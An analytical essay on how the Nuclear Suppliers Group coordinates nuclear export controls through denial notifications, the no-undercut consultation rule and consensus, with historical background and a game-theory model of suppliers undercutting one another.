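# Denial Notifications, No-Undercut Commitments and the Consensus Rule in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and What They Imply for AI Exports

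## How nuclear suppliers coordinate exports without a treaty

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an informal group of 48 governments that follow common guidelines when exporting nuclear goods and industrial goods that also have nuclear uses. Its members include the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Germany and Japan. They want civil nuclear trade to continue without feeding weapons programmes, but a buyer refused by one country can try another. Members therefore tell each other, in confidence, when they refuse certain exports, and they agree not to approve a sale that another member has refused without first consulting that member. The group decides by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Governments that supply AI chips and chipmaking equipment also face buyers who shop around, and they can draw on about fifty years of experience with the nuclear arrangement.

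### Two sets of guidelines, two lists

The guidelines have two parts, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, publishes both on the group's behalf. The fullest official description of the guidelines is the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which the members agreed and Argentina submitted as chair.

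Part 1 covers goods made for nuclear use: uranium and plutonium, reactors and their equipment, heavy water and similar reactor materials, plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and the technology for each. Enrichment, which concentrates the fissile part of natural uranium, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, are the most sensitive because they are the two routes to bomb material. The goods in Part 1 are called the Trigger List because exporting one of them triggers a requirement for IAEA inspection in the receiving country. An item belongs on the list if it was especially designed or prepared for processing, using or producing fissile material.

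Part 2 dates from 1992 and contains the dual-use list, which covers ordinary industrial goods that could also make a major contribution to a bomb or to an uninspected fuel cycle. Members define these goods by narrow technical parameters, since most buyers have nothing to do with nuclear work. In 2025, for example, they revised the entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand, by lowering the controlled range of outlet temperatures and adding helium (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Because the entries are so precise, a buyer can order a machine that falls just outside the limits. Since 2004 the guidelines have also included a catch-all control, a power to require a licence for an unlisted item when it is or may be meant for a weapons programme.

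### Safeguards on one plant and safeguards on a whole country

Exporting an item on the Trigger List triggers inspections called safeguards. IAEA inspectors count and measure nuclear material to check that nobody has diverted it to weapons. How much they may inspect depends on the agreement the country has signed.

An item-specific agreement covers only named material, facilities or equipment. If a country imports a reactor under such an agreement, inspectors can track the fuel going in and the spent fuel coming out, and can say with some confidence whether that reactor is supplying a weapons programme. They have no right to visit an enrichment plant that the country built itself.

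Under a full-scope agreement, which the IAEA calls "comprehensive", a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on its territory or under its control. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, count 182 states with such an agreement at the end of 2024. Forty of those states had no additional protocol in force. The protocol widens inspectors' access, and without it the IAEA cannot confirm that a state has declared everything.

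The NSG makes full-scope safeguards a condition of Trigger List exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. Under paragraph 4(a) of Part 1 of its guidelines (published by the IAEA as Revision 13), suppliers should transfer these items to such a state only if it has brought into force a safeguards agreement covering all source and special fissionable material (roughly, uranium, thorium and plutonium) in its current and future peaceful activities. This condition applies even to the sale of a single reactor.

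The Zangger Committee, which is older than the NSG, sets looser conditions. Its 39 member governments interpret the export clause of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which every party except the five recognised nuclear powers agrees not to acquire nuclear weapons. The committee set out its conditions in a paper of March 2026, which the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) reprints. For a sale to a country outside the treaty, it requires a promise of no diversion to weapons, safeguards on the supplied goods and on the material that passes through them, and safeguards again if the buyer re-exports. Inspection of the single facility is enough. A reactor sale by a member of both bodies, such as China, can therefore meet the Zangger conditions and still break the NSG's.

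This matters most for Pakistan, which never joined the NPT and so never took on the treaty's duty to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. Its agreements with the IAEA cover particular facilities, including the Chinese-built reactors at Chashma, but not the plants that make material for its weapons. The rule applies to Pakistan even though it has nuclear weapons, because the NSG follows the NPT in recognising as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested before 1967. The NSG's official account describes the two countries that tested in May 1998 as non-nuclear-weapon states, without naming India or Pakistan. To pass the full-scope test, Pakistan would have to open everything to inspectors, which it could not do while still making bombs. India is in the same position but has traded under a special exemption since 2008.

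In May 2016, Pakistan wrote to the IAEA to declare that it would follow the NSG guidelines for its own exports. According to the IAEA text, such a declaration gives a government outside the group no rights or privileges, and no member checks whether that government complies.

### Who decides on an export

The guidelines are not legally binding. Each member commits to applying them through its own legislation and decides on its own exports. A company that wants to sell a reactor component abroad applies to its own government. Officials check the component against the national version of the list, obtain formal assurances from the importing government, consider whether the sale might help a weapons programme, and then grant or refuse the licence under national law. The other 47 governments have no vote, and the NSG says it "does not take collective decisions on licence applications as a group".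 Each government is also responsible for punishing violations. An older text of Part 2, the *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, leaves it to each supplier to set up licensing procedures and include enforcement measures.

The NSG coordinates exports less tightly than CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western allies controlled sales to the Soviet bloc. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), an archival history of the NSG, notes that each CoCom member could veto the others' exports. NSG members have no such veto, so if one government licenses a sale that all the others consider improper, the licence is still legally valid and the goods can be shipped.

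Membership is based on letters in which each government tells the IAEA's director general that it will act in accordance with the guidelines. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* shows that governments also accept later amendments this way, in notes from their individual diplomatic missions. Existing members admit a new one by consensus. They consider whether it can supply listed goods, whether its export controls have a basis in law, and whether it is a party in good standing to the NPT or an equivalent treaty, but the NSG calls these "factors" and does not treat them as strict conditions. China joined on 27 May 2004, and its later defence of the Pakistani reactors depends on that date.

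Members do not have to update their lists at the same time. They agree changes at each annual meeting, and the IAEA publishes a consolidated text every three years. Each government chooses whether to update its list after the meeting or after the IAEA publication. An item could in principle need a licence in one member country a year or two before it needs one in another.

The NSG has no formal secretariat and no general budget. Its members make decisions at an annual Plenary, under a chair that usually changes each year. Between Plenaries, a Consultative Group works on the guidelines and lists with advice from technical experts. Just before each Plenary, members meet at an Information Exchange Meeting to share what they know about suspicious buyers. Japan's mission in Vienna circulates the documents, Germany hosts the public website, and the United States runs the NSG Information Sharing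 System, the group's confidential channel.

According to the IAEA text, few NPT parties have been refused exports, and almost all refusals concerned countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. Outsiders cannot check this claim because, as Maletta and colleagues point out, the NSG neither collects nor publishes figures on approvals and denials.

### From India's test to the Warsaw decisions

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device built with the help of Canadian and American technology, including the CIRUS research reactor. Canada had supplied CIRUS without safeguards, partly because the two countries agreed the transfer before the IAEA existed. The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, discussed a response with his planning staff that July, and the United States then invited the main suppliers to talks. It could not easily use the Zangger Committee, which existed to interpret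 the NPT, because France, a major exporter, had refused to join the treaty.

Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London in 1975. The seven governments quickly agreed on a list of goods, assurances from buyer governments, physical protection of nuclear material, controls on passing goods to third countries, and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. They could not agree on whether to require full-scope safeguards. Before the September 1975 meeting, British officials thought that four of the seven supported the requirement and that two more would accept it if France did. Stewart traces the French refusal to a foreign policy inherited from de Gaulle. France regarded the NPT as discriminatory, and its officials told the British that they did not want a nuclear CoCom.

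Around 28 November 1975, France accepted a version of the guidelines without the full-scope condition. The suppliers, by then fifteen, held a full meeting in September 1977 and agreed to publish the guidelines, which the IAEA printed in February 1978. The group did not meet in full again until March 1991.

Stewart's own documents suggest that France shares the blame for this gap with others, although he lays most of it on France. France's refusal explains why there was no full-scope rule. It explains the absence of meetings less well, because French officials also told Britain that they would not block meetings if there was general support for them, and West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all wanted to continue. The Carter administration, in office from January 1977, cared most about stopping reprocessing and moved that argument into a separate international study of the nuclear fuel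 cycle. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that the study had in effect shelved the safeguards question. He had also suggested to the British that once the guidelines were out, France could say that the group's work was complete.

Meanwhile, Pakistani engineers were building gas centrifuges to enrich uranium. They mostly bought parts that also had ordinary uses, rather than complete nuclear equipment, which the guidelines already covered. A centrifuge needs an inverter, for example, to supply its motor with high-frequency current, but inverters also drive lifts and many other machines. Stewart, working from British government files, finds that Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking inverters for enrichment. He argues that Britain took several years to put together ad hoc controls because it had no forum for coordinating with other suppliers.

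British files show how a government tried to coordinate export controls without a forum. In October 1978 a Department of Trade official reluctantly accepted that the only practicable way to stop one shipment was to put inverters under national export control. Britain then had to persuade the other possible sellers one at a time. It approached the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland, which it believed made suitable inverters, then six more countries that it thought might be able to make them. It did not approach a further group that included the Soviet Union, China, India, Spain and Brazil. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

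It is not clear that regular meetings of the London group would have stopped the 1978 inverter exports to Pakistan. The group was still meeting in 1976 and 1977, when Britain already had its first information, and it had discussed such "grey area" goods without seriously considering controls. Britain also had its own reasons to approach governments one by one, because it feared that Moscow might exploit the matter to draw Pakistan closer and knew that France preferred informal contacts. Stewart thinks a group that kept meeting would probably have become the main place to coordinate dual-use controls. That seems right over ten years or so, since by the 1980s some countries controlled these goods and others did not, with no body to bring them into line.

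Iraq changed the politics of nuclear export controls. It ran a secret weapons programme while it was a party to the NPT and under the safeguards the treaty requires. It bought dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and used them to build items on the Trigger List. The suppliers met again in The Hague in March 1991. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use controls, later denied that Iraq had revealed the problem; in his view, the war created the support needed for an early agreement. A committee at the 1990 NPT review conference had already called for full-scope safeguards and for coordination on goods outside the treaty's export clause. France, which had resisted the full-scope condition, indicated by March 1991 that it was ready to accept it, and joined the NPT in August 1992.

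The working group met four times in nine months, and the members adopted the results in Warsaw between 31 March and 3 April 1992. They created the dual-use guidelines and list, and they made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state. British officials recorded that the condition allowed some exceptions on safety grounds. They also recorded that suppliers could honour existing contracts, a form of grandfathering, with a presumption that they would bring them into line as soon as possible. In a memorandum that accompanied the dual-use list, the members also undertook to notify one another of refused exports and to consult before approving an export that another had refused.

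## Reporting a refused export to the other suppliers

Suppose a firm applies for a licence to export a machine tool on the dual-use list, and the licensing officer refuses the licence under national law because the buyer may be working for a weapons programme. Before 1992, the buyer could then order a similar machine from another member country, whose officials might never learn of the refusal. Under the Memorandum of Understanding that the members adopted at Warsaw in April 1992, the officer's government must send the other members a notice of the refusal, called a denial notification.

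The memorandum is no more binding than the guidelines. Governments accepted it by exchanging diplomatic notes dated 3 April 1992, and Russia's note followed on 16 June, according to the editors' notes to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Memorandum of Understanding Implementing Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment* (1992). The American State Department supplied the text for publication, but later practice is harder for outsiders to follow because the group keeps its meetings confidential. The official account that the IAEA published in May 2026 describes the exchange of notifications in a few lines, without a timetable or a description of the form.

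The members drew little attention to the procedure at the time. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992) announced a list of some 65 items but did not mention notices of refusal. In Britain the minister Douglas Hogg (1992) told Parliament that July that the 27 governments intended to bring the new arrangements into effect by the end of the year. An archive summary of a British Foreign Office letter on the draft texts, *Pages 43-44 from FCO 177-695*, does describe a denial notification procedure, along with the power of subscribing governments to block an undesirable newcomer. Control over membership matters for such a procedure because each notice reveals what one government suspects about a foreign buyer.

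### Which refusals a government reports

*Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* (Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko, 2007) quotes the central clause of the memorandum, under which a government should give the others "prompt notification" when it decides, "pursuant to the Guidelines", not to authorise the transfer of an item on the dual-use list. The duty therefore begins with an actual decision on a listed item, and that decision must be based on the guidelines.

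The guidelines say a supplier should refuse an export if a non-nuclear-weapon state would use the item in a nuclear explosive or in fuel-cycle work without safeguards, or if there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert it to such activities or to nuclear terrorism. But a government can refuse an export for other reasons. Thorne, the former chair of the dual-use working group, noted that a supplier may restrict nuclear-related goods to a country because of its conduct on human rights. Read literally, the memorandum does not require the supplier to notify the others of that refusal.

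American officials relied on a similar reading in a dispute over the Australia Group, the parallel arrangement for chemical and biological goods. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, described the dispute in *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002). Since 1996 the United States had refused 27 licences for goods on the Australia Group's list, to destinations that included China, India and Syria, and had reported none of the refusals. The State Department argued that it did not have to report them because they rested on grounds other than chemical and biological proliferation. Officials of the group's secretariat disagreed and wanted every refusal of a listed item reported. The State Department's own papers weakened its case, since they showed that officials had reviewed 13 of the applications for those proliferation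 concerns.

Under the dual-use guidelines, a licensing officer should consider, among other factors, whether another supplier has ever refused the same end user, and more notices make that easier to check. But a notice also obliges other suppliers to consult before approving a similar sale. If governments reported every refusal, they could slow one another's trade over foreign-policy disputes unrelated to nuclear weapons.

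### The message and its lifetime

A notification must describe the refused item, because other governments could not otherwise recognise an essentially identical transfer. Part 1 of the guidelines, in the version printed in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), refers to "entities" that are the object of notifications, so a notification must also identify a buyer or user. Entries are also dated. The public documents do not make clear whether a government must explain its reasons or name the middlemen.

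Members have disagreed about how much information denial notifications should include. Several non-proliferation experts told GAO that Russia had blocked consensus in the three export control regimes to which it belonged on subjects including broadening the information in these notifications. GAO did not say in which of the three this happened.

The notice goes out through the NSG Information Sharing System, a secure database that Los Alamos National Laboratory developed and that began operating around 1993. In 2002, notices reached members an average of two days after the system received them. At the time, the Australia Group sent notices on paper once a week, and the Missile Technology Control Regime, which covers missile parts, did so once a month. When GAO asked for records, State Department officials retrieved the nuclear ones in minutes but took six months to retrieve the paper ones,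 because they had to search through drawers of files.

Besides speed, the database helps officials see patterns across refusals. American officials showed GAO how they could search it for signs that a country was trying one supplier after another. An officer learns little from one refused pump but would probably notice four refusals of similar pumps in four countries, all for buyers in the same city.

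The two-day figure does not include the time a government takes to send the notice. The NSG set no deadline beyond the word "prompt", and GAO could not measure this delay because some members entered the date they refused the licence and others the date they sent the notice. Making the date a required field on an electronic form would not solve this unless all members understood the field the same way.

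Appeals are one cause of the delay. The United States did not report a refusal until the exporter had finished an appeal or given up the right to one. In August 2002, after GAO's enquiries, Commerce Department officials recommended reporting as soon as the exporter received formal notice of the intent to refuse. The State Department proposed either asking exporters to forgo appeals or circulating a provisional notice, a "denial on inquiry", until the case was final. The chair of one export control regime told GAO that even a month's delay would give a country more than enough time to find another source.

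A deadline might not have helped much. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and other dual-use goods, set a 60-day deadline for reporting refusals of its more sensitive dual-use items and called for a summary of the rest every six months. GAO found that members met this schedule only about 36 per cent of the time between 1997 and 2001. The Wassenaar secretariat objected that officials had not finished entering the notices in the database, so the true figure may have been higher.

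The official account gives no fixed lifetime for a notification and no procedure for renewing or withdrawing one. The 2011 text of Part 1 refers to "active" notifications, which implies that others have lapsed or that governments have withdrawn them. Under the memorandum, the restriction on a transfer ends if another government consults the one that refused, decides to approve the sale anyway and informs the rest. The other members then no longer have to consult about that transfer.

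The missing details matter because the reasons for suspecting a buyer can become outdated. A notice that never expired would keep a factory under suspicion long after its owners and products had changed, but a buyer could wait out one that expired quickly.

### Trigger List goods and unlisted goods

The members created this procedure for dual-use goods, and the public documents describe no equivalent for refusals of Trigger List items, probably in part because members need it less there. Under the full-scope rule, no supplier should sell a reactor to a non-nuclear-weapon state that lacks full-scope safeguards, so a supplier can judge such a sale without being told of another member's refusal. A dual-use decision depends much more on what officials know about the particular buyer.

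That explanation covers only part of the Trigger List, though. Since 1994 suppliers have also had to satisfy themselves that a Trigger List export would not contribute to proliferation, even where the buyer's country meets every formal condition. Anthony and colleagues report Thorne's view that this provision brought subjective judgement into otherwise objective rules. If a government refuses reactor equipment to a treaty member because it distrusts that country's intentions, the other suppliers would want to know, but the published texts don't oblige that government to send them a denial notification.

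Part 1 does contain a narrower duty to inform. Under paragraph 4(b) of the 2011 text, a supplier may exceptionally sell Trigger List goods to a country without full-scope safeguards when the sale is essential for the safe operation of an existing, safeguarded plant. A supplier that intends to authorise or deny such a sale should inform the others and, if appropriate, consult them. This differs usefully from the dual-use procedure because suppliers are informed before the decision is final, and of approvals as well as refusals.

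Zangger Committee members also exchange information about these goods, but their returns list exports rather than refusals. According to a committee history in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, members agreed by 1974 to circulate the returns confidentially every April, listing actual exports, or licences issued, to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT. A supplier could learn from them what others had sold to India or Pakistan.

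The clause in the memorandum covers only items on the dual-use list, so it did not apply when a government used a catch-all control to refuse an export of goods on neither list. Some governments began to report such refusals anyway. The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), the US Commerce Department office that handled dual-use licences, said in 1999 that it was active in reporting catch-all denials for goods bound for "end users of proliferation concern". The United States already had catch-all controls for nuclear uses when President George H. W. Bush extended similar controls to chemical, biological and missile programmes in December 1990. By 1998 most NSG members had catch-all controls too, including 21 of the 29 that replied to an American survey of all 35 members that year.

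According to GAO, these reports were still voluntary in 2002. They also depended on national law, which varied. In some countries, officials could require a licence only if they could show that the exporter knew of the weapons use. In others, including the United States, it was enough that the exporter suspected it. The same sale could therefore be refused in one country and never reach a licensing decision in another.

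In 2004 the group added catch-all controls to its guidelines. The official account of that change mentions no duty to report refusals under these controls, so it is unclear whether reporting has become an obligation. The members did more to identify which unlisted goods deserve attention. GAO's *U.S. Efforts to Combat Nuclear Networks Need Better Data on Proliferation Risks* (2007) reports that the United States led the group in drawing up watch lists of nuclear technologies that members do not formally control.

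### When more than one government has refused buyers in a country

Since July 2011, dual-use refusals have also been relevant to the most sensitive Trigger List sales. Paragraph 6 of Part 1 urges restraint in transferring sensitive facilities, equipment and technology, and material usable for weapons. The members added that this restraint applies especially when a country has entities on its territory that are subject to "active NSG Guidelines Part 2 denial notifications from more than one NSG Participating Government".

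Officials considering a sale of enrichment equipment would search the database for buyers in the destination country and check which notices are still active and which governments issued them. The description requires notices from at least two governments, though one from each could be enough. Requiring two governments presumably protects a country from the suspicions, or the commercial interests, of a single supplier. The wording leaves some doubt about whether both governments must have refused the same entity or could have refused different firms.

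Meeting the description strengthens a general call for restraint but does not bar the sale. The conditions listed immediately after that call are much firmer. Suppliers should not authorise enrichment or reprocessing exports unless the recipient, among other things, belongs to the NPT, complies fully with it, and is not the subject of an unresolved IAEA finding that it broke its safeguards agreement. The clause on denial notifications therefore matters most for countries that meet these conditions but have suspicious buyers within their borders.

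The clause also makes missing notices more serious. If one government formally refuses a firm and a second only advises its exporter to drop the deal, the database contains one notice and the threshold is not met. The threshold is also not met if one of two notices expires. Because notifications are confidential, the country concerned may be unable to find out that refused purchases by a private company on its territory have made a supplier more cautious about selling it an enrichment plant.

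### Refusals that never reach the system

GAO's 2002 report contains the most detailed public evidence on reporting, but it is more than twenty years old, and much of it covers the four export control regimes together. GAO counted 951 denial notifications across the NSG, the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and Wassenaar, although the regimes had begun reporting at different times. Three countries had submitted 66 per cent of the notifications, or about 630. The United States reported heavily in each regime. GAO withheld the other countries' names because they were classified.

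Between 45 and 65 per cent of members, depending on the regime, had never reported a refusal. GAO did not give the figure for each regime, but the NSG had 40 members, so between 18 and 26 of them had never submitted a notification.

Some governments may never have reported a denial because they had none to report. American and foreign officials suggested to GAO that some members received few applications for listed goods, or had refused none. The NSG's membership gives this explanation some support. Anthony and colleagues show that six countries joined between 1997 and 2002, which left them little time to refuse anything. They also point out that every EU country takes part in the NSG because most listed goods move freely inside the single market, although several of those countries neither make such goods nor serve as important transit points.

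Low numbers of reported denials may also reflect weak enforcement, since a country that does not enforce its controls will refuse few licences. When Belarus joined the NSG in 2000, the State Department still had concerns about its enforcement of some arms-related controls. American officials also told GAO that Russia, a founding member through the Soviet Union, did not yet have an effective export control system. A country that reports no denials could therefore be a cautious one with no nuclear industry or a careless one with a large industry. In 2000, an internal analysis of one regime recommended finding out why members submitted so few notices, but GAO saw no evidence that anyone had done so.

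Governments can also stop a sale without formally refusing a licence. Officials in Australia, France and Japan, among others, discouraged exporters from submitting applications that would probably be denied. Exporters may prefer this to a formal rejection, and officials have one less case to process. It doesn't breach the memorandum, because there is no decision to notify. But when the buyer tries another supplier, that supplier finds no record of the first attempt in the database. This seems the most serious weakness in the reporting system, because it can occur even when a government takes export controls seriously and has spotted a suspicious order.

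Outsiders can detect these failures only by comparing a government's own licensing records with the notices it sent. GAO found the 27 missing reports to the Australia Group by making this comparison for the United States, but it had no access to other countries' licensing records. The best-documented lapse is therefore that of the United States, one of the most active reporters, and how well other countries report remains unknown.

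The State Department replied that the report had not revealed any shortcomings significant for non-proliferation. In response, GAO cited Russia's sale of nuclear fuel to India and weaknesses in the regimes' procedures, but no sale that had gone ahead because a notice was missing. Such a case would be very hard to find, since the seller would not know that there was anything to report.

Governments may since have become more guarded about sharing information as the group has grown. Anthony and colleagues warned in 2007 that some states in a larger group might hold back for fear that others would leak the information or use it for commercial advantage. National privacy laws also limit what officials can pass on. No newer count shows whether these fears have reduced reporting. Without published figures, outsiders cannot tell how many current members have never sent a notification.

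### The claim that almost all refusals concern unsafeguarded programmes

According to the official account, almost all refusals have concerned states with unsafeguarded programmes. This claim answers a long-standing complaint that the suppliers deprive other countries of nuclear technology, but the account gives no figures to support it.

The passage also dates from at least September 1997, when the first edition of the account was published. Anthony and colleagues quote it from that edition, with "rejections" where the 2026 edition has "refusals". Since then the group has grown from 34 members to 48, adopted catch-all controls and spent years discussing suspicious purchases by Iran, a party to the NPT. The nearly unchanged wording suggests that the proportion was not recounted for the 2026 edition, though it could have stayed the same.

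GAO's figures cannot confirm the claim, because its published breakdown groups the 951 notifications by the country that sent them and does not give the destinations of the refused goods. Any count of notifications would also omit the informal refusals in Australia, France and Japan.

The phrase "unsafeguarded nuclear programmes" is also ambiguous. It clearly covers those of India and Pakistan. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside full-scope safeguards, so a refusal to sell to Iraq before 1991 could be classified either way. So could a refusal to sell to a trading company in Dubai or Malaysia, where the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan operated, if officials suspected that the goods would be sent on to a weapons programme elsewhere.

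The claim is partly true by definition, because suppliers are supposed to refuse dual-use goods that might be used for a bomb or an uninspected fuel cycle. A refusal that follows the guidelines will therefore usually concern a suspected programme of that kind. The suspicion may still be wrong, and the buyer's country has not necessarily rejected safeguards.

Paragraph 6 gives another reason for caution. A non-nuclear-weapon state without full-scope safeguards is already ineligible for nearly all Trigger List goods, so the 2011 clause about denial notifications would add very little if suppliers refused exports only to such states. The members evidently expected that some buyers in countries under full-scope safeguards would be refused by more than one supplier. There may be few such buyers, and "almost all" may still be right. A yearly count of refusals by destination, without buyers' names,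 would settle the question, and the group could compile one from its own database.

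## Checking a proposed sale against another supplier's refusal

A denial notification has an effect only if another government acts on it. The same 1992 memorandum sets out how members should respond, in a clause that officials call the no-undercut commitment. In the text that Anthony and colleagues reproduce, a government "should not authorize" a transfer "essentially identical" to one that another member has refused, unless it first consults the member that sent the notice. The clause does not define "essentially identical" or say what a consultation involves, so licensing officials have to decide both themselves.

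### From the search to the decision

Suppose Country A has refused to license the sale of a machine on the dual-use list, and a company in Country B now wants to sell a similar machine to the same buyer. B's licensing officer searches the NSG Information Sharing System for the buyer and for that type of machine. Under the *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, an earlier refusal to the same end user is a factor in any licensing decision, even if it involved different goods. If A had refused the buyer a vacuum pump, B should weigh that refusal when the buyer orders a machine tool, but B would have no duty to consult A, because that duty arises only when the two sales match.

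B alone decides whether the two sales match, because the clause doesn't let A or the group's chair rule on it. If B wants the business, it can decide, sincerely or not, that the two machines are too different, and A may never learn that the question came up.

If B accepts that the sales match, it contacts A. The clause sets no deadline for A's answer and doesn't specify which facts A must disclose. Group meetings are too rare to help. The dual-use consultation body that Anthony and colleagues described in 2007 met at least once a year, and few exporters could keep a customer waiting that long. Presumably officials in the two capitals deal with each other directly. A explains its refusal as far as its secrecy and privacy laws allow, and B can add what it knows about the buyer.

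B then decides under its own law. If it refuses, it sends its own notice. If it approves, it should tell all the other members, and after that none of them has to consult A about such a sale.

A can object, present evidence or ask for more time, but it cannot veto the sale. Once the two governments have consulted, B may license the machine.

In 1999 BXA, the American licensing office, described the commitment in stronger terms than the clause does, writing that a refusal "should be honored by other member countries", which could consult if they wished to disagree. On that reading, a government that receives a notice would normally refuse too, and would have to justify approving the sale. The group's current account, which the IAEA published, is closer to the clause, since it requires only that members not approve such sales "without first consulting with the State that issued the notification".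 If B consulted and then approved the sale, an American official might regard the approval as a broken promise, while B could reply that it had done everything it undertook to do.

One refusal obliges every other member to consult, until any one of them approves a sale and so releases the rest. The rule probably works this way because Country C gains nothing by holding back once B has sold the buyer the same machine. But a buyer equipping a factory may want twenty machines. On a plain reading of the clause, B's approval of one removes the duty to consult on the other nineteen, so a persistent buyer needs to find only one lenient government among 48.

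### A flow-forming machine with one roller more

A flow-forming machine presses rollers against a spinning metal blank and stretches it over a core until it becomes a thin, seamless tube. Manufacturers make gas cylinders and rocket casings this way. Enrichment plants need similar tubes for centrifuge rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium isotopes. The dual-use list covers machines that have three or more rollers and can be fitted with numerical control, which lets a computer guide the rollers.

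In an invented case, a company that makes gas cylinders orders a machine from Country A. The machine has three rollers and can form tubes up to 300 millimetres across. Country A's officials find that the company shares an address with a purchasing agent for an enrichment programme, so they refuse an export licence and notify the other members. Six months later the company orders a machine from a firm in Country B. This one is from a different maker, has four rollers and can form tubes up to 280 millimetres across.

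It makes more sense for the officer to ask whether the new machine could do the work that worried A than to compare the specification sheets, which differ in every line. The rotors of Pakistan's early centrifuges were roughly 100 to 150 millimetres across, so either machine could form one, and the extra roller makes no difference. The officer should treat the sale as essentially identical to the one A refused and consult A.

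Suppose A tells B about the shared address, and staff from B's embassy visit the factory and find a working cylinder line that could use the machine. B now has reason to think A was wrong about the factory, though A may have been right about the agent. B can still refuse. If it approves the sale, the guidelines already call for a statement from the end user of where and how it will use the machine, and an assurance that nobody will use the machine or any replica of it for a nuclear explosive or for unsafeguarded fuel-cycle work. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, B should also secure the right to consent to any resale abroad.

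The company could also have changed the order in ways that put it beyond the commitment:

- It could ask for a machine with two rollers and no means of adding more. B would have no duty to consult about an unlisted machine, and only a catch-all control would give it a reason to look at the sale at all.
- It could place the order through a sister company. The machine would be the same, but B's search would turn up nothing under the new name unless somebody had connected the two firms.
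- It could buy the rollers, the frame and the control unit separately. In 1999 BXA proposed that some entries on the dual-use list should name the parts they control, partly so that American exporters could compete on equal terms, and the members agreed that year to set up working groups on components.

A broad test of similarity would catch more of these orders, but each notice would also cover more kinds of machine. One government's mistaken suspicion could then hold up many sales to an honest manufacturer. Under a narrow test, a buyer can get around a refusal by changing a specification that doesn't affect what the machine can do.

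### What a supplier gains and loses by undercutting

Nuclear suppliers have long worried about one another's sales. In the early 1970s, the founders of the Zangger Committee wanted export conditions "on a basis of fair commercial competition", according to the committee's history in the NPT Briefing Book. A government that refuses a sale is certain to lose the money but gains security only if its competitors refuse too.

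Suppose suppliers A and B are each deciding whether to sell a machine to the same buyer. A sale is worth 10 to the supplier that makes it, but if the buyer gets the machine, each supplier suffers a security loss of 8, whoever sold it. If both refuse, each gets 0. If only one sells, it gets 10 − 8 = 2 and the supplier it undercut gets −8. If both sell, they split the revenue and each gets 5 − 8 = −3. The table lists A's result before B's.

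| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| **A sells** | 2, −8 | −3, −3 |

If the suppliers meet only once, A does better by selling, whether or not B sells. It gets 2 instead of 0 if B refuses, and −3 instead of −8 if B sells. The same is true of B, so both sell and get −3, although each would get 0 if both refused. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma.

Repeated dealings change the result. Suppose orders of this kind keep arriving, and each supplier refuses them until the other undercuts it, after which both sell every time. Let w be the weight that a supplier gives to the next sale compared with the present one, so that with w = 0.4 a loss of 10 next time counts like a loss of 4 now. A supplier that undercuts gains 2 at once and then loses 3 on every later sale. The later losses add up to 3w + 3w² + 3w³ and so on, which equals 3w/(1 − w). Undercutting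 does not pay if that sum is at least 2:

3w/(1 − w) ≥ 2, so 3w ≥ 2 − 2w, and w ≥ 0.4.

Joint refusal can therefore last if both suppliers give the future a weight of 0.4 or more. Governments that expect to deal with each other for decades can easily meet this condition, but one that expected few further orders, or badly needed the revenue this year, might not.

Now suppose B's security loss is only 2, perhaps because the buyer is far away or friendly to B. B gets 8 by selling alone, 3 if both sell and 0 if both refuse. A's threat to start selling too no longer deters B, because B prefers both selling to both refusing, however much it values future payoffs. Once B sells, A gets −8 if it keeps refusing and −3 if it sells, so A sells too and joint refusal ends.

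If the security loss c is between 5 and 10, joint refusal holds only if suppliers give the future a weight of at least (10 − c)/5, which is 0.4 for a loss of 8 and 0.8 for a loss of 6. If the loss is 5 or less, open competition leaves a supplier no worse off than joint refusal, so the threat of it cannot sustain joint refusal even when suppliers deal with each other repeatedly.

A might try to pay B to refuse, but with these numbers no payment would leave both better off. When the two move from both selling to both refusing, A gains 3 and B loses 3. Payment could work only if their combined security losses exceeded the 10 that the sale earns.

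The calculation also shows how consultation can work without a veto. B may put its loss at 2 because it doesn't know what A knows about the buyer. If A shows B the buyer's link to an enrichment programme, B may raise its estimate to 8, and then it has its own reasons to refuse. Consultation achieves much less when A and B both understand the buyer but have conflicting interests. The clause does not distinguish between these two cases.

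### What the calculation leaves out

The model has only two suppliers, and each sees immediately whether the other has sold. Both know what the sale is worth and how much it would harm security. The buyer has no other source and cannot build the machine itself, so if both suppliers refuse, it cannot get one. The model measures money and security in the same units, although governments rarely combine them this way, and the ministry that tracks export earnings is often not the one responsible for preventing nuclear proliferation.

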